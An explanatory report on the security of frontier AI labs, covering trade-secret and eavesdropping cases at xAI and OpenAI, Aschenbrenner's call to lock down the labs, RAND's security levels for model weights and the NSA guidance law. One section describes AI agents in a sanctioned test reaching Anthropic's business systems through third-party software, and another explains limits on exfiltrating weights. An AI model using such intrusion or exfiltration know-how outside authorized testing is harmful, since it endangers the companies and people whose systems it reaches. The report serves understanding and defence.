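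The FBI opened a criminal investigation into xAI's allegations while the company's civil suit was under way. In October 2025, Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, said Li could protect himself from prosecution by staying silent, but could lose the civil suit as a result.

The conflict arises because the Fifth Amendment works differently in criminal and civil cases. A criminal jury may not treat a defendant's silence as a sign of guilt. In a civil suit, Li can still refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, but the court may allow jurors to assume that the answers would have hurt him. If xAI's lawyers ask whether he opened the copied files after he resigned, prosecutors can use a yes against him, while xAI can ask the jury to treat a refusal to answer as a sign that he did. Refusing to answer also would not erase anything he has already written down. Defendants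 in his position often ask the judge to pause the civil case until prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, though the judge need not agree.

Tishler says the FBI must show that Li took a trade secret, intended to use it for OpenAI's benefit and knew that this would harm xAI. That would be ordinary trade secret theft rather than economic espionage, because the alleged beneficiary is an American company.

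No criminal charges against Li had been reported by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about the status of the inquiry, because the FBI does not normally announce when it closes one. xAI's suit against Li is separate from its suit against OpenAI, and the judge's rulings in OpenAI's favor did not decide whether Li had stolen anything.

### Why the case against OpenAI failed

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI too, accusing it of poaching several employees and encouraging them to bring secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. In her order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI had instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time.

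Lin had not held a trial, so she had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true. Even so, xAI had described its former employees' conduct but not OpenAI's. Lin also rejected the theory that OpenAI was responsible for what its recruits did before they joined.

Tishler summarized the law as requiring proof that OpenAI "actually received and used" the secrets. The statute is slightly broader, because a company can also be liable for acquiring a secret without using it. But the company must at least have known, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly, and xAI had not alleged facts from which a court could infer that.

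xAI then narrowed its case to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4, because its own forthcoming updates to ChatGPT were struggling to match Grok at advanced reasoning. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June, and did so "with prejudice", which means that xAI cannot file the claims again. According to Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses xAI lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026), she held that talking about past work is a routine part of recruitment and does not by itself suggest an attempt to obtain secrets. Otherwise, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". Nor had xAI shown that anyone at OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or knew that he might be doing so.

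Employers hiring from rivals also have difficulty separating secrets from skill. An interviewer who asks a researcher how she improved a model's reasoning wants to judge her ability, but a full answer may include methods her old company keeps secret. Lin's ruling leaves employers free to ask. A company that loses secrets through a departing employee will usually have to sue the employee, unless it can find a message or a witness connecting the rival that hired them to the theft. The employee may have far less money than the rival.

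xAI had two chances to describe wrongdoing by OpenAI's recruiters and failed both times, though the ruling does not show that the recruiters did nothing wrong. xAI also had commercial reasons to sue, since the two companies compete for the same engineers and customers. OpenAI called the suit part of Musk's "campaign of harassment".

### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan's case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI found an audio recorder in a San Francisco conference room that its executives used for confidential meetings. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the FBI's complaint places Alfozan near the room about six times in September. The room had no camera at the time, so OpenAI installed one. On 5 October,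 after the company had removed the recorder, the camera filmed him entering and looking behind the television.

The FBI says he also left a bag unattended in another room, containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder. Investigators found that someone had used his wife's AI chatbot account to ask how to build a continuous recorder, have speech trigger it, listen live and encrypt the memory card. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on 9 October, and the FBI arrested him the same day.

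If the complaint is accurate, this is strong circumstantial evidence that Alfozan knew about the recorder, because few people have an innocent reason to search behind that television. Whether he obtained anything from it is unknown. The data on the device was encrypted, and the authorities have not said they recovered a conversation. OpenAI says there is no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The discussions in such a room could still be valuable, and a recorder leaves no trace in the logs that companies use to catch people copying files.

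Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

### The alleged Saudi links

Alfozan, 35, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at Meta. He became a US permanent resident in 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors made most of their claims about Saudi Arabia to keep him in jail before trial, so those claims concern whether he would flee and are not elements of the crime. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, gives many of the claims and the replies. Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026) adds figures from the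 defence's bail request.

| What prosecutors allege | How the defence answers |
|---|---|
| Alfozan had no authority to use the conference room. | It was an open room where anybody could work. |
| Agents found parts for recording devices at his home. | They were for home monitoring projects, including a smart litter box for the family's cat. |
| He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. | He usually travels this way: 96 of the 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021 were one-way. |
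| The Saudi government bought tickets for his wife and baby son after his arrest. When that flight fell through, a Saudi military official booked another. | The official is her sister's husband and acted privately. She had to renew her visa and planned to return. |
| A member of the Saudi royal family exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with him and tried to recruit him for an AI project. | There is no evidence that he spied for Saudi Arabia. |

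The one-way ticket is very weak evidence that Alfozan planned to flee if the defence is right that he bought one-way tickets about 70% of the time. Someone planning to flee would presumably always buy one, so the ticket is only about 1.4 times as likely if he planned to flee as if he did not. Its date, two weeks after someone installed the recorder, is more suspicious.

The messages are harder to dismiss. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. But engineers at frontier labs receive many job offers, and enthusiasm about working in one's home country is not an offer to steal for it. Prosecutors have not released any message in which the royal asked for OpenAI's secrets.

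### Held in October, released in November

On 19 October Judge Alex Tse, a federal magistrate in San Francisco, ordered Alfozan held without bail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Tse saw a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court. Tse was particularly troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay whatever bail he set, which he compared to a "blank check". Bail discourages defendants from fleeing because they, or people close to them, would lose money, and that deterrent is missing if a foreign government pays. Tse said he would rather see members of Alfozan's family put up their own assets.

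Tse changed his mind on 24 November and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must provide $500,000 himself, and three long-standing friends must guarantee the rest. This arrangement answers the objection to the consulate's offer, because he and his friends would lose the money if he fled. He must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

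"There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. He reasoned that a case limited to interception did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail. Prosecutors had presented messages, travel records and the consulate's letter, which suggest some ties to the Saudi government, but they had not shown that Alfozan recorded anyone on Saudi Arabia's behalf. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* overstates the ruling by reporting that prosecutors presented no proof of ties to the government. Tse did not decide whether Alfozan had planted the device, which is a question for trial.

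### Why the charge is not economic espionage

To convict Alfozan of intercepting oral communications, prosecutors need to prove that he deliberately used, or tried to use, a device to record private conversations. They do not have to show that the people in the room discussed a trade secret or that he meant to pass anything to Riyadh. Because the offence includes attempts, the recorder need not have captured a usable sentence.

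The economic espionage statute, § 1831, also covers attempts, so the memory card's encryption would not rule out a charge. But prosecutors would have to prove that Alfozan was after trade secrets and tie his purpose to the Saudi state. In a filing the day before the October hearing, they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that his conduct was criminal in any case. That is correct for the interception charge, but leaving his purpose open would not be enough under § 1831.

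The espionage case against Ding had failed on this point seven weeks before Alfozan's arrest, largely because of timing. The timing in Alfozan's case is better for the prosecution, because his alleged contacts with the Saudi royal began in 2025, well before anyone hid the recorder. But the public evidence does not connect those contacts to the recorder. A message asking what OpenAI's executives were planning would connect them. Proof that the proposed job was with a state body, and that Alfozan meant to bring the recordings with him, might also be enough.

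Prosecutors had a practical reason to start with a simpler charge, because Alfozan was due to leave the country three days after his arrest. They say the investigation continues and "may result in additional serious charges".

### How officials and the press described the defendants

Officials described Alfozan's case in much broader terms than the charges against him. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said it showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" mattered to national security. US Attorney Craig Missakian presented the arrest as part of an effort to prosecute "those who seek to steal our technology". But according to the Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), Alfozan faces no charge of foreign espionage, and the government has not said whether he acted alone.

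The Justice Department put nationality first when it announced the arrests of both Ding and Alfozan. In 2024 it introduced Ding as "a national of the People's Republic of China and resident of Newark, California", and its announcement about Alfozan began "Saudi national". Both men were permanent residents of the United States, and neither initially faced a charge that required a foreign beneficiary. Mentioning citizenship is easier to justify for Ding, whom prosecutors accused from the start of secretly working with Chinese companies, than for Alfozan, whose complaint alleged no foreign purpose. These announcements do not suggest that the department singles out Chinese defendants in its headlines, though two examples cannot show how it treats defendants in general.

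Reporters were less consistent in how they identified Alfozan. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* used his job. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, and Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, used his nationality. Combs's headline appeared after the judge had said there was no spy story. The conservative commentator Sexton (2026), in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, called Alfozan a spy six days after his arrest and used the case to raise a question about every foreign employee.

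Bloomberg Law and the Washington Examiner, by contrast, described Li only as a researcher or engineer. Neither their reports nor Tishler's comments mentioned China or his nationality, probably in part because the main accuser was a company complaining about an American competitor, so his origins had no bearing on the claim. Yet if prosecutors charged Li, a study that sorts defendants by surname, as Andrew Chongseh Kim's did, would probably count him as a defendant of Chinese heritage. A reader who saw only the total might mistake a dispute between two Californian companies for evidence about Chinese spying.

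Alfozan's arrest also revived an argument about whether AI companies should employ so many foreigners. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some technology leaders consider the industry's dependence on foreign talent a security risk, while others want to recruit more people from abroad. In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship for them. A single case doesn't show how often foreign employees spy, and because Alfozan is Saudi, there is no obvious reason why stricter vetting for links to China would have stopped him. According to the accusers, a review of download logs exposed Li and a camera caught Alfozan, and both methods work on employees of any nationality.

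## The call to secure the labs: Aschenbrenner's dismissal and RAND's security levels

OpenAI fell out with one of its researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over how well it guarded its secrets. Aschenbrenner worked on the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote an internal memo warning that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might steal "key algorithmic secrets", meaning the methods behind OpenAI's models. After what he describes as a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board.

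Aschenbrenner said in a June 2024 podcast interview that OpenAI's human resources department had called his worry about CCP espionage "racist" and "unconstructive". He also received a formal warning, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the news in The Information, reported that the company had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Their source did not say what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that future AI would need, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI found it when it searched his computer. Tech Newsday's *Former OpenAI employee alleges plan for AGI bidding war* reports that the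 passage the company considered confidential was a projection that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do complex mental work at least as well as people, would arrive by 2027 or 2028. He denies that the projection was sensitive. NDTV quotes him telling the podcast that the company made it "very explicit" that the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of the company's security, and said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

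Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company. They disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether OpenAI would have searched for it had he not written to the board. The company had other reasons to distrust him. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he says that investigators questioned him about his team's loyalty. His account is the only evidence for the remark about racism, since neither the memo nor the warning is public. The commentary *OpenAI #8* calls the accusation "totally absurd". A warning about a government's spies is not a claim about an ethnic group, but readers who have not seen the memo cannot judge whether it also contained anything about colleagues.

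### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

About two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that spread far beyond the industry. Fortune (2025) describes how he then turned it into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. Its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, contains an argument with four premises:

1. AGI could arrive around 2027, and whoever leads in it will have a decisive military advantage.
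2. That lead depends on secrets, chiefly training methods at first and model weights later.
3. The labs protect these secrets no better than an ordinary start-up would, so China can take them.
4. Only a government can keep out another government's best spies.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the labs needed state-grade protection and had to start work on it years before building AGI, because secure data centres take years to develop. He wanted computers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, research staff working in rooms built for classified material, security clearances, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Without better security, he predicted, the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, by June 2026 at the latest.

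Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticized the first premise, arguing that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI's rapid progress since then has weakened that objection. The case for better security also does not depend on the exact year, since a later date would mainly give the labs more time to prepare.

### How long a stolen secret stays valuable

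Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods make computing power about three times as effective each year. RAND's later figure, a halving of the computing needed every eight months, implies nearly the same rate. At that pace, two years of secret methods give a lab the same advantage as eight to ten times as much hardware. Aschenbrenner thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so on his numbers one year of leaked methods would cancel the controls' effect.

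By the same arithmetic, stolen secrets lose their value quickly. A thief who copied everything today but did no further research would be about a third as efficient as the victim after a year. A spy who stays inside a lab and keeps reporting is therefore far more dangerous than an engineer who leaves with one batch of files.

Rivals can also work a secret out for themselves. Aschenbrenner thought that current methods would soon run short of training data and that China would then be stuck unless it obtained American breakthroughs. He named reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as a candidate for such a breakthrough, and he was right about the technique. OpenAI released its first model trained this way to reason at length in September 2024 but did not publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation,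 meaning that it had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. A customer can do that, so guards and security clearances would do little to prevent it.

No public case has shown that Chinese spies stole a breakthrough of the kind Aschenbrenner described before his deadline passed. This is weak evidence that they did not, because successful espionage usually stays secret. DeepSeek's work is better evidence against the premise, since it suggests that Chinese engineers did not need to steal a breakthrough to get past the obstacle.

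Stolen weights also lose value as newer models come out. Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would not do much for China. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. The thief could immediately use it to develop a better successor, so the stolen copy would not have to stay current for long.

### Whether the thief also needs computers

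A thief needs much less computing power to run a model than to train one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, someone who stole GPT-4 could generate nearly 12 trillion words for what it cost to train. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, or how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

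This is enough for someone who wants to use a model for hacking or to remove its safety restrictions. Competing with the model's owner requires large data centres, whether or not the weights are stolen, because it means serving millions of customers or running thousands of copies of the model to do research.

The value of stolen methods depends even more on hardware. Suppose an American lab has ten times the computing power of a Chinese rival and methods ten times as efficient, giving it a hundredfold effective advantage. If the rival steals every method, the American lab loses most of that advantage but still leads tenfold. Aschenbrenner answered that China might well build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, which would leave methods as the only American lead to protect. His argument is therefore strongest if export controls fail or China outbuilds the United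 States, and weaker while chips remain scarce in China.

### Did the labs leak?

For the third premise, Aschenbrenner relied mostly on what he had seen and heard. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or separation between projects. He also wrote that labs kept material on easily hacked commercial software and that researchers talked too freely at San Francisco parties. Friends had told him that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had emailed job offers to nearly everyone listed on Google's Gemini paper. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research, though Andreessen called this his own assumption.

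Much of this is hearsay from a man with a grievance against one of the labs, but he also had two pieces of firmer evidence. Google DeepMind had placed its own security at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4 in its published safety framework, and the first indictment of Linwei Ding had shown how easily an engineer could get files past Google's monitoring. Neither showed that Chinese intelligence was obtaining the labs' secrets.

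In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a similar warning in public at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He said that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and came down to "a few lines of code". China was known for large-scale industrial espionage, he said, and people were surely trying to steal such secrets and "may be succeeding". He did not describe any particular theft, but he asked for more help from the US government. The warning suited his politics, since he has long favoured a tougher American policy towards China, but a chief executive gains little commercially by admitting that his company may have been robbed.

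### Can only a government stop a government?

Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal an AGI's weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project.

His own evidence also shows the limits of official protection. He lists the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government among the successes of foreign spies. The wartime atomic bomb project, his model of secrecy imposed just in time, is a mixed precedent. He recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement of graphite that German scientists had got wrong, and how this secrecy helped send their project in the wrong direction. But Soviet agents took the design of the plutonium bomb out of Los Alamos despite military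 guards and censorship, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it.

State-grade protection can make theft harder and slower, but not impossible. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the measures used, which RAND had described in much more detail a few days before *Situational Awareness* appeared.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A company at SL3 should be able to stop the third class of attacker and any weaker attacker. RAND did not quantify the loss of speed, so the last column of this table lists the restrictions that cause it.

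| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protections for the weights | What it costs in speed and openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Standard commercial security tools and cloud providers | Very little |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews | Strict rules on remote work; regular training and drills |
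| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Few people with access; software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of defence | Researchers lose free access to the weights; monitors watch sensitive work |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers | Preventing leaks outranks other goals; tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors |
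| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely separate network; protection equal to that for top-secret material; eight independent layers | Security outranks keeping the service running; nobody enters the site unsupervised |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights of a large model fill terabytes. If the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying out a two-terabyte file takes 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. The limit does little to protect training methods, for which RAND's 2026 study uses a separate set of five "insight security levels".

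The 2024 study concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Several SL5 measures had yet to be developed. The experts consulted largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a lab had to limit access to its weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity and collaboration.

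RAND's security levels match protection to threats, but a company or government still has to decide which threats a given model should be protected against. RAND did not say that every lab should reach SL5. Readers who cite RAND in support of Aschenbrenner's full programme are also relying on his view of what AI will become.

Aschenbrenner defended slowing research for security by comparing a lab that keeps its secrets and works at 90% speed with one that works at full speed and loses everything. The comparison favors his case because it sets a small slowdown against a total loss. Suppose instead that half of a lab's advances currently leak, and count only those it keeps to itself. Measures that slow the lab by 10% are worthwhile if they bring leakage below about 44%, but measures that halve its speed would have to stop every leak just to break even. The protections at SL2 and SL3, which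 slow research less, pass this test easily. The case for SL5 depends on how much is leaking and how much the isolation slows research, and nobody has published good figures for either.

### What the labs had promised by 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to protect weights before either text appeared. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that outsiders could use its most capable models only through a controlled interface, so that only it and Microsoft held the weights. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in the same article that the models could plausibly matter to national security within two years.

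Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted policies that call for stronger security as models become more dangerous, though these policies are voluntary and the companies can change them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it moved to the third level of its own security scale, which should stop most thieves, including capable criminal groups. That level does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, the threat that most concerned Aschenbrenner. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, likewise requires stronger controls for models that the company rates "High" for dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, partly because one company might be unable to meet the strictest standards by itself.

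Work on SL5, the highest level, has since moved beyond RAND. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, wants to give American labs the option of deploying SL5 within three years, as one of its leaders explained in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in May 2026. It calls for rules that fit AI data centres and reduce the loss of productivity. Labs that have the option may still choose not to use it, and much work remains between a first draft of the standard and a working data centre. Some members of Congress have proposed that the National Security Agency help write guidance for the labs.

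### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up founded a few months earlier by former staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), showed that Anthropic was still exposed. It had sent AI agents to look for weaknesses under a programme that invites outside researchers to test Anthropic's systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary business software from other suppliers. Cathedral says they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on the workplace chat service Slack in which staff discussed advanced models.

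Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which it said held some business contact details and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," a spokesperson said (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic cut off the access the same day and found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses.

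Anthropic and Cathedral also disagree about how the test was done and what it means. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that, by that account, the "12 hours" cover only the successful part of the search. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), summarising the original Washington Post report, describes the dispute most fully. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, as good research practice requires, and called its findings a wake-up call for American companies.

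Both companies had something at stake. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the government, had contracts with three federal agencies and was valued at $1.4 billion. Its board includes Andreessen, whose guess about nightly downloads Aschenbrenner had quoted two years earlier. Anthropic had its reputation to protect and was already in conflict with the Trump administration over military uses of its models. Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, gave the most useful opinion after reviewing Cathedral's draft report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that managing the risk from outside software is difficult for every company, but that Anthropic could have done better.

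An unnamed Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That is a reasonable inference about business systems, but it does not show that China could take Anthropic's weights. The agents never reached the weights, and RAND assumes in its security levels that a company guards its weights much more closely than its sales records.

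The Slack messages matter more. Neither company has said what was in them, but if they described how Anthropic trains its models, Cathedral had reached the kind of secret that Aschenbrenner thought most urgent to protect, in the kind of commercial software he had complained about. Jacob Coxon, who had publicly resigned from Anthropic the month before, had also criticised the company for relying on conventional business software.

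### Objections to locking down the labs

Some critics think Aschenbrenner's proposals would help create the danger he describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes an arms race more likely and makes it harder for countries to treat the technology as a common threat to humanity. His own text gives this some support, because he wrote that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped how important AGI would be, and a huge American programme to guard it would help alert them. But Chinese intelligence was already seeking jet-engine designs in 2017, so silence would not have protected the labs from ordinary espionage.

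*Peter Jordan's Quick takes* raises the more unusual objection that better security may strengthen the incentive to race, because nobody would gain much by paying to train a model if anyone could steal it. The logic is sound for the extreme case, but labs spent enormous sums on training while their security was, on Aschenbrenner's account, terrible. They could still earn money by selling access, and being first was still worth a lot.

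A more practical worry is the effect on safety research. The essay *Implications of the AI Security Gap* accepts that labs are far from being able to resist a state, but warns that getting there would slow research on safety, as well as on capabilities, "a lot". Researchers who study how a model works often need direct access to its weights, which the higher security levels restrict, and outside experts would find it even harder to get access. Aschenbrenner believed that security would help safety overall, because a lead of one or two years would let an American lab pause to fix problems, while a lead of one or two months would not. This works only if the leading lab uses the extra time that way, and competition with other American labs gives it a reason not to, even if they all keep their secrets from China.

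Secrecy on this scale would also concentrate power. A few officials and executives would decide what the most capable AI systems did, while employees who objected would face monitoring, limits on leaving and possible imprisonment for disclosing secrets. Aschenbrenner himself took a complaint to the board, sent a safety document to three outsiders, lost his job and then told the public. Under the rules he recommends, sending the document and going public might have been crimes. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including constitutional lawyers, about how to secure a national AI project. A project of this kind would need courts or legislators with enough access to check it, and a protected way for staff to report wrongdoing, but both would increase the number of people who know its secrets.

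Finally, tighter security would place foreign staff under suspicion. Aschenbrenner proposed vetting and closely monitoring the few dozen people who needed to know each breakthrough, and did not call for excluding anyone by nationality. Most of RAND's measures, such as the cap on how fast data can leave, do not depend on a person's origin either. But security clearances usually require citizenship and a review of the applicant's foreign relatives and contacts. Labs that required clearances for all research staff would lose many researchers, and those with family in China would find it hardest to stay.

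## The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act and its supporters

In June 2025 four members of the House of Representatives proposed that the government study how vetting and clearances might work for advanced AI. Their Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have required the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive US networks, to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the technology from theft. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the bill with John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. LaHood and Gottheimer led the House subcommittee on the NSA, and Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi led the select committee on China. The bill never left committee, but in December 2025 Congress enacted a much weaker version of the idea.

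### What the playbook had to contain

The House text of U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would have the NSA look for weaknesses in AI developers and their data centres, especially weaknesses that ordinary computer systems do not share. The agency would identify what would help a thief most, including models, their components and "core insights" into how to train, run and engineer them. It would also set out ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks.

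The playbook would cover only AI whose theft, in the NSA director's judgement, would pose a "grave national security threat". The bill gives examples, such as systems that match human experts in biological weapons, hacking, persuasion or AI research, but sets no threshold of computing power. It defines theft more broadly than trade secret law does, because it includes "exploitation of public interfaces", which could cover distillation. Nobody could go to prison under that definition, because it only sets the scope of the NSA's advice.

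The bill gave the NSA no power over companies. The agency would have reported to the intelligence committees after 90 and 270 days and published a public version, with a classified annex if necessary. *RELEASE* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, promised that the bill would protect AI systems "by implementing cybersecurity standards", but nothing in the text implements such standards.

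In the most ambitious part, the NSA had to say which levels of security, "if any", would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI. It also had to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government setting, including how the project would protect model weights, control access, vet staff and decide on their security clearances.

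The bill did not explain why Congress needed this study. But if RAND was right that labs would probably need government help to reach its highest security level, officials who waited until a model was a top-priority target for theft would have little time to work out where to put it and who could work on it. The sponsors seem to have considered the project a serious option, because Gottheimer's office listed support for "potential United States secure development pathways" among the bill's aims. But the bill did not commit anyone to building anything, and under a rule of construction, the question about government involvement did not authorise "any regulatory or enforcement action".

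The NSA would also have had to interview experts, visit labs and work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from hostile states. RAND fits this description. The bill exempted these consultations from the federal law on advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings, so companies could have advised the NSA in private on rules of good practice for themselves.

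### How the playbook became guidance

The official record of the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* shows no hearing, vote or other action after the bill's referral to the House Intelligence Committee. But the committee put the playbook almost unchanged into section 411 of its annual intelligence bill, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which it approved by voice vote on 10 September 2025. The published text kept the study of a government-run project, including its vetting and clearances, and gave the NSA up to a year for the final report.

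The Senate was less interested in a playbook. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) included only a "test-bed" where the NSA and AI companies could do security research together. On 19 November, two members of that committee, Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona), introduced a milder version of the House bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). Their bill also went to committee and had no recorded vote.

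Negotiators settled the matter in the annual defence act, to which they attached the intelligence bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the defence act as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, which makes it a suitable vehicle for measures that would otherwise stall. The resulting provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), became law on 18 December 2025.

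| | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the NSA must write | A playbook | Guidance | Guidance |
| Danger | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced groups | States and other well-resourced groups | Hostile states only |
| Study of a government-run project | Yes | No | No |
| Staff vetting | Yes, with clearances, within that study | Yes, as advice on insider threats | Not mentioned |
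| Consulting AI developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None in the section |
| Version for the public | Required | Required | Optional |

The law keeps the least controversial part of the bill. The NSA can choose whom to consult and whether to release the guidance outside classified channels, and it has no deadline. The law also fits the known cases poorly. The section calls for strategies against "nation-state adversary cyber threats" and never mentions employees, but Linwei Ding was an insider at Google rather than a hacker. Guidance on protecting a lab from Chinese hackers might still have incidentally helped Google catch him.

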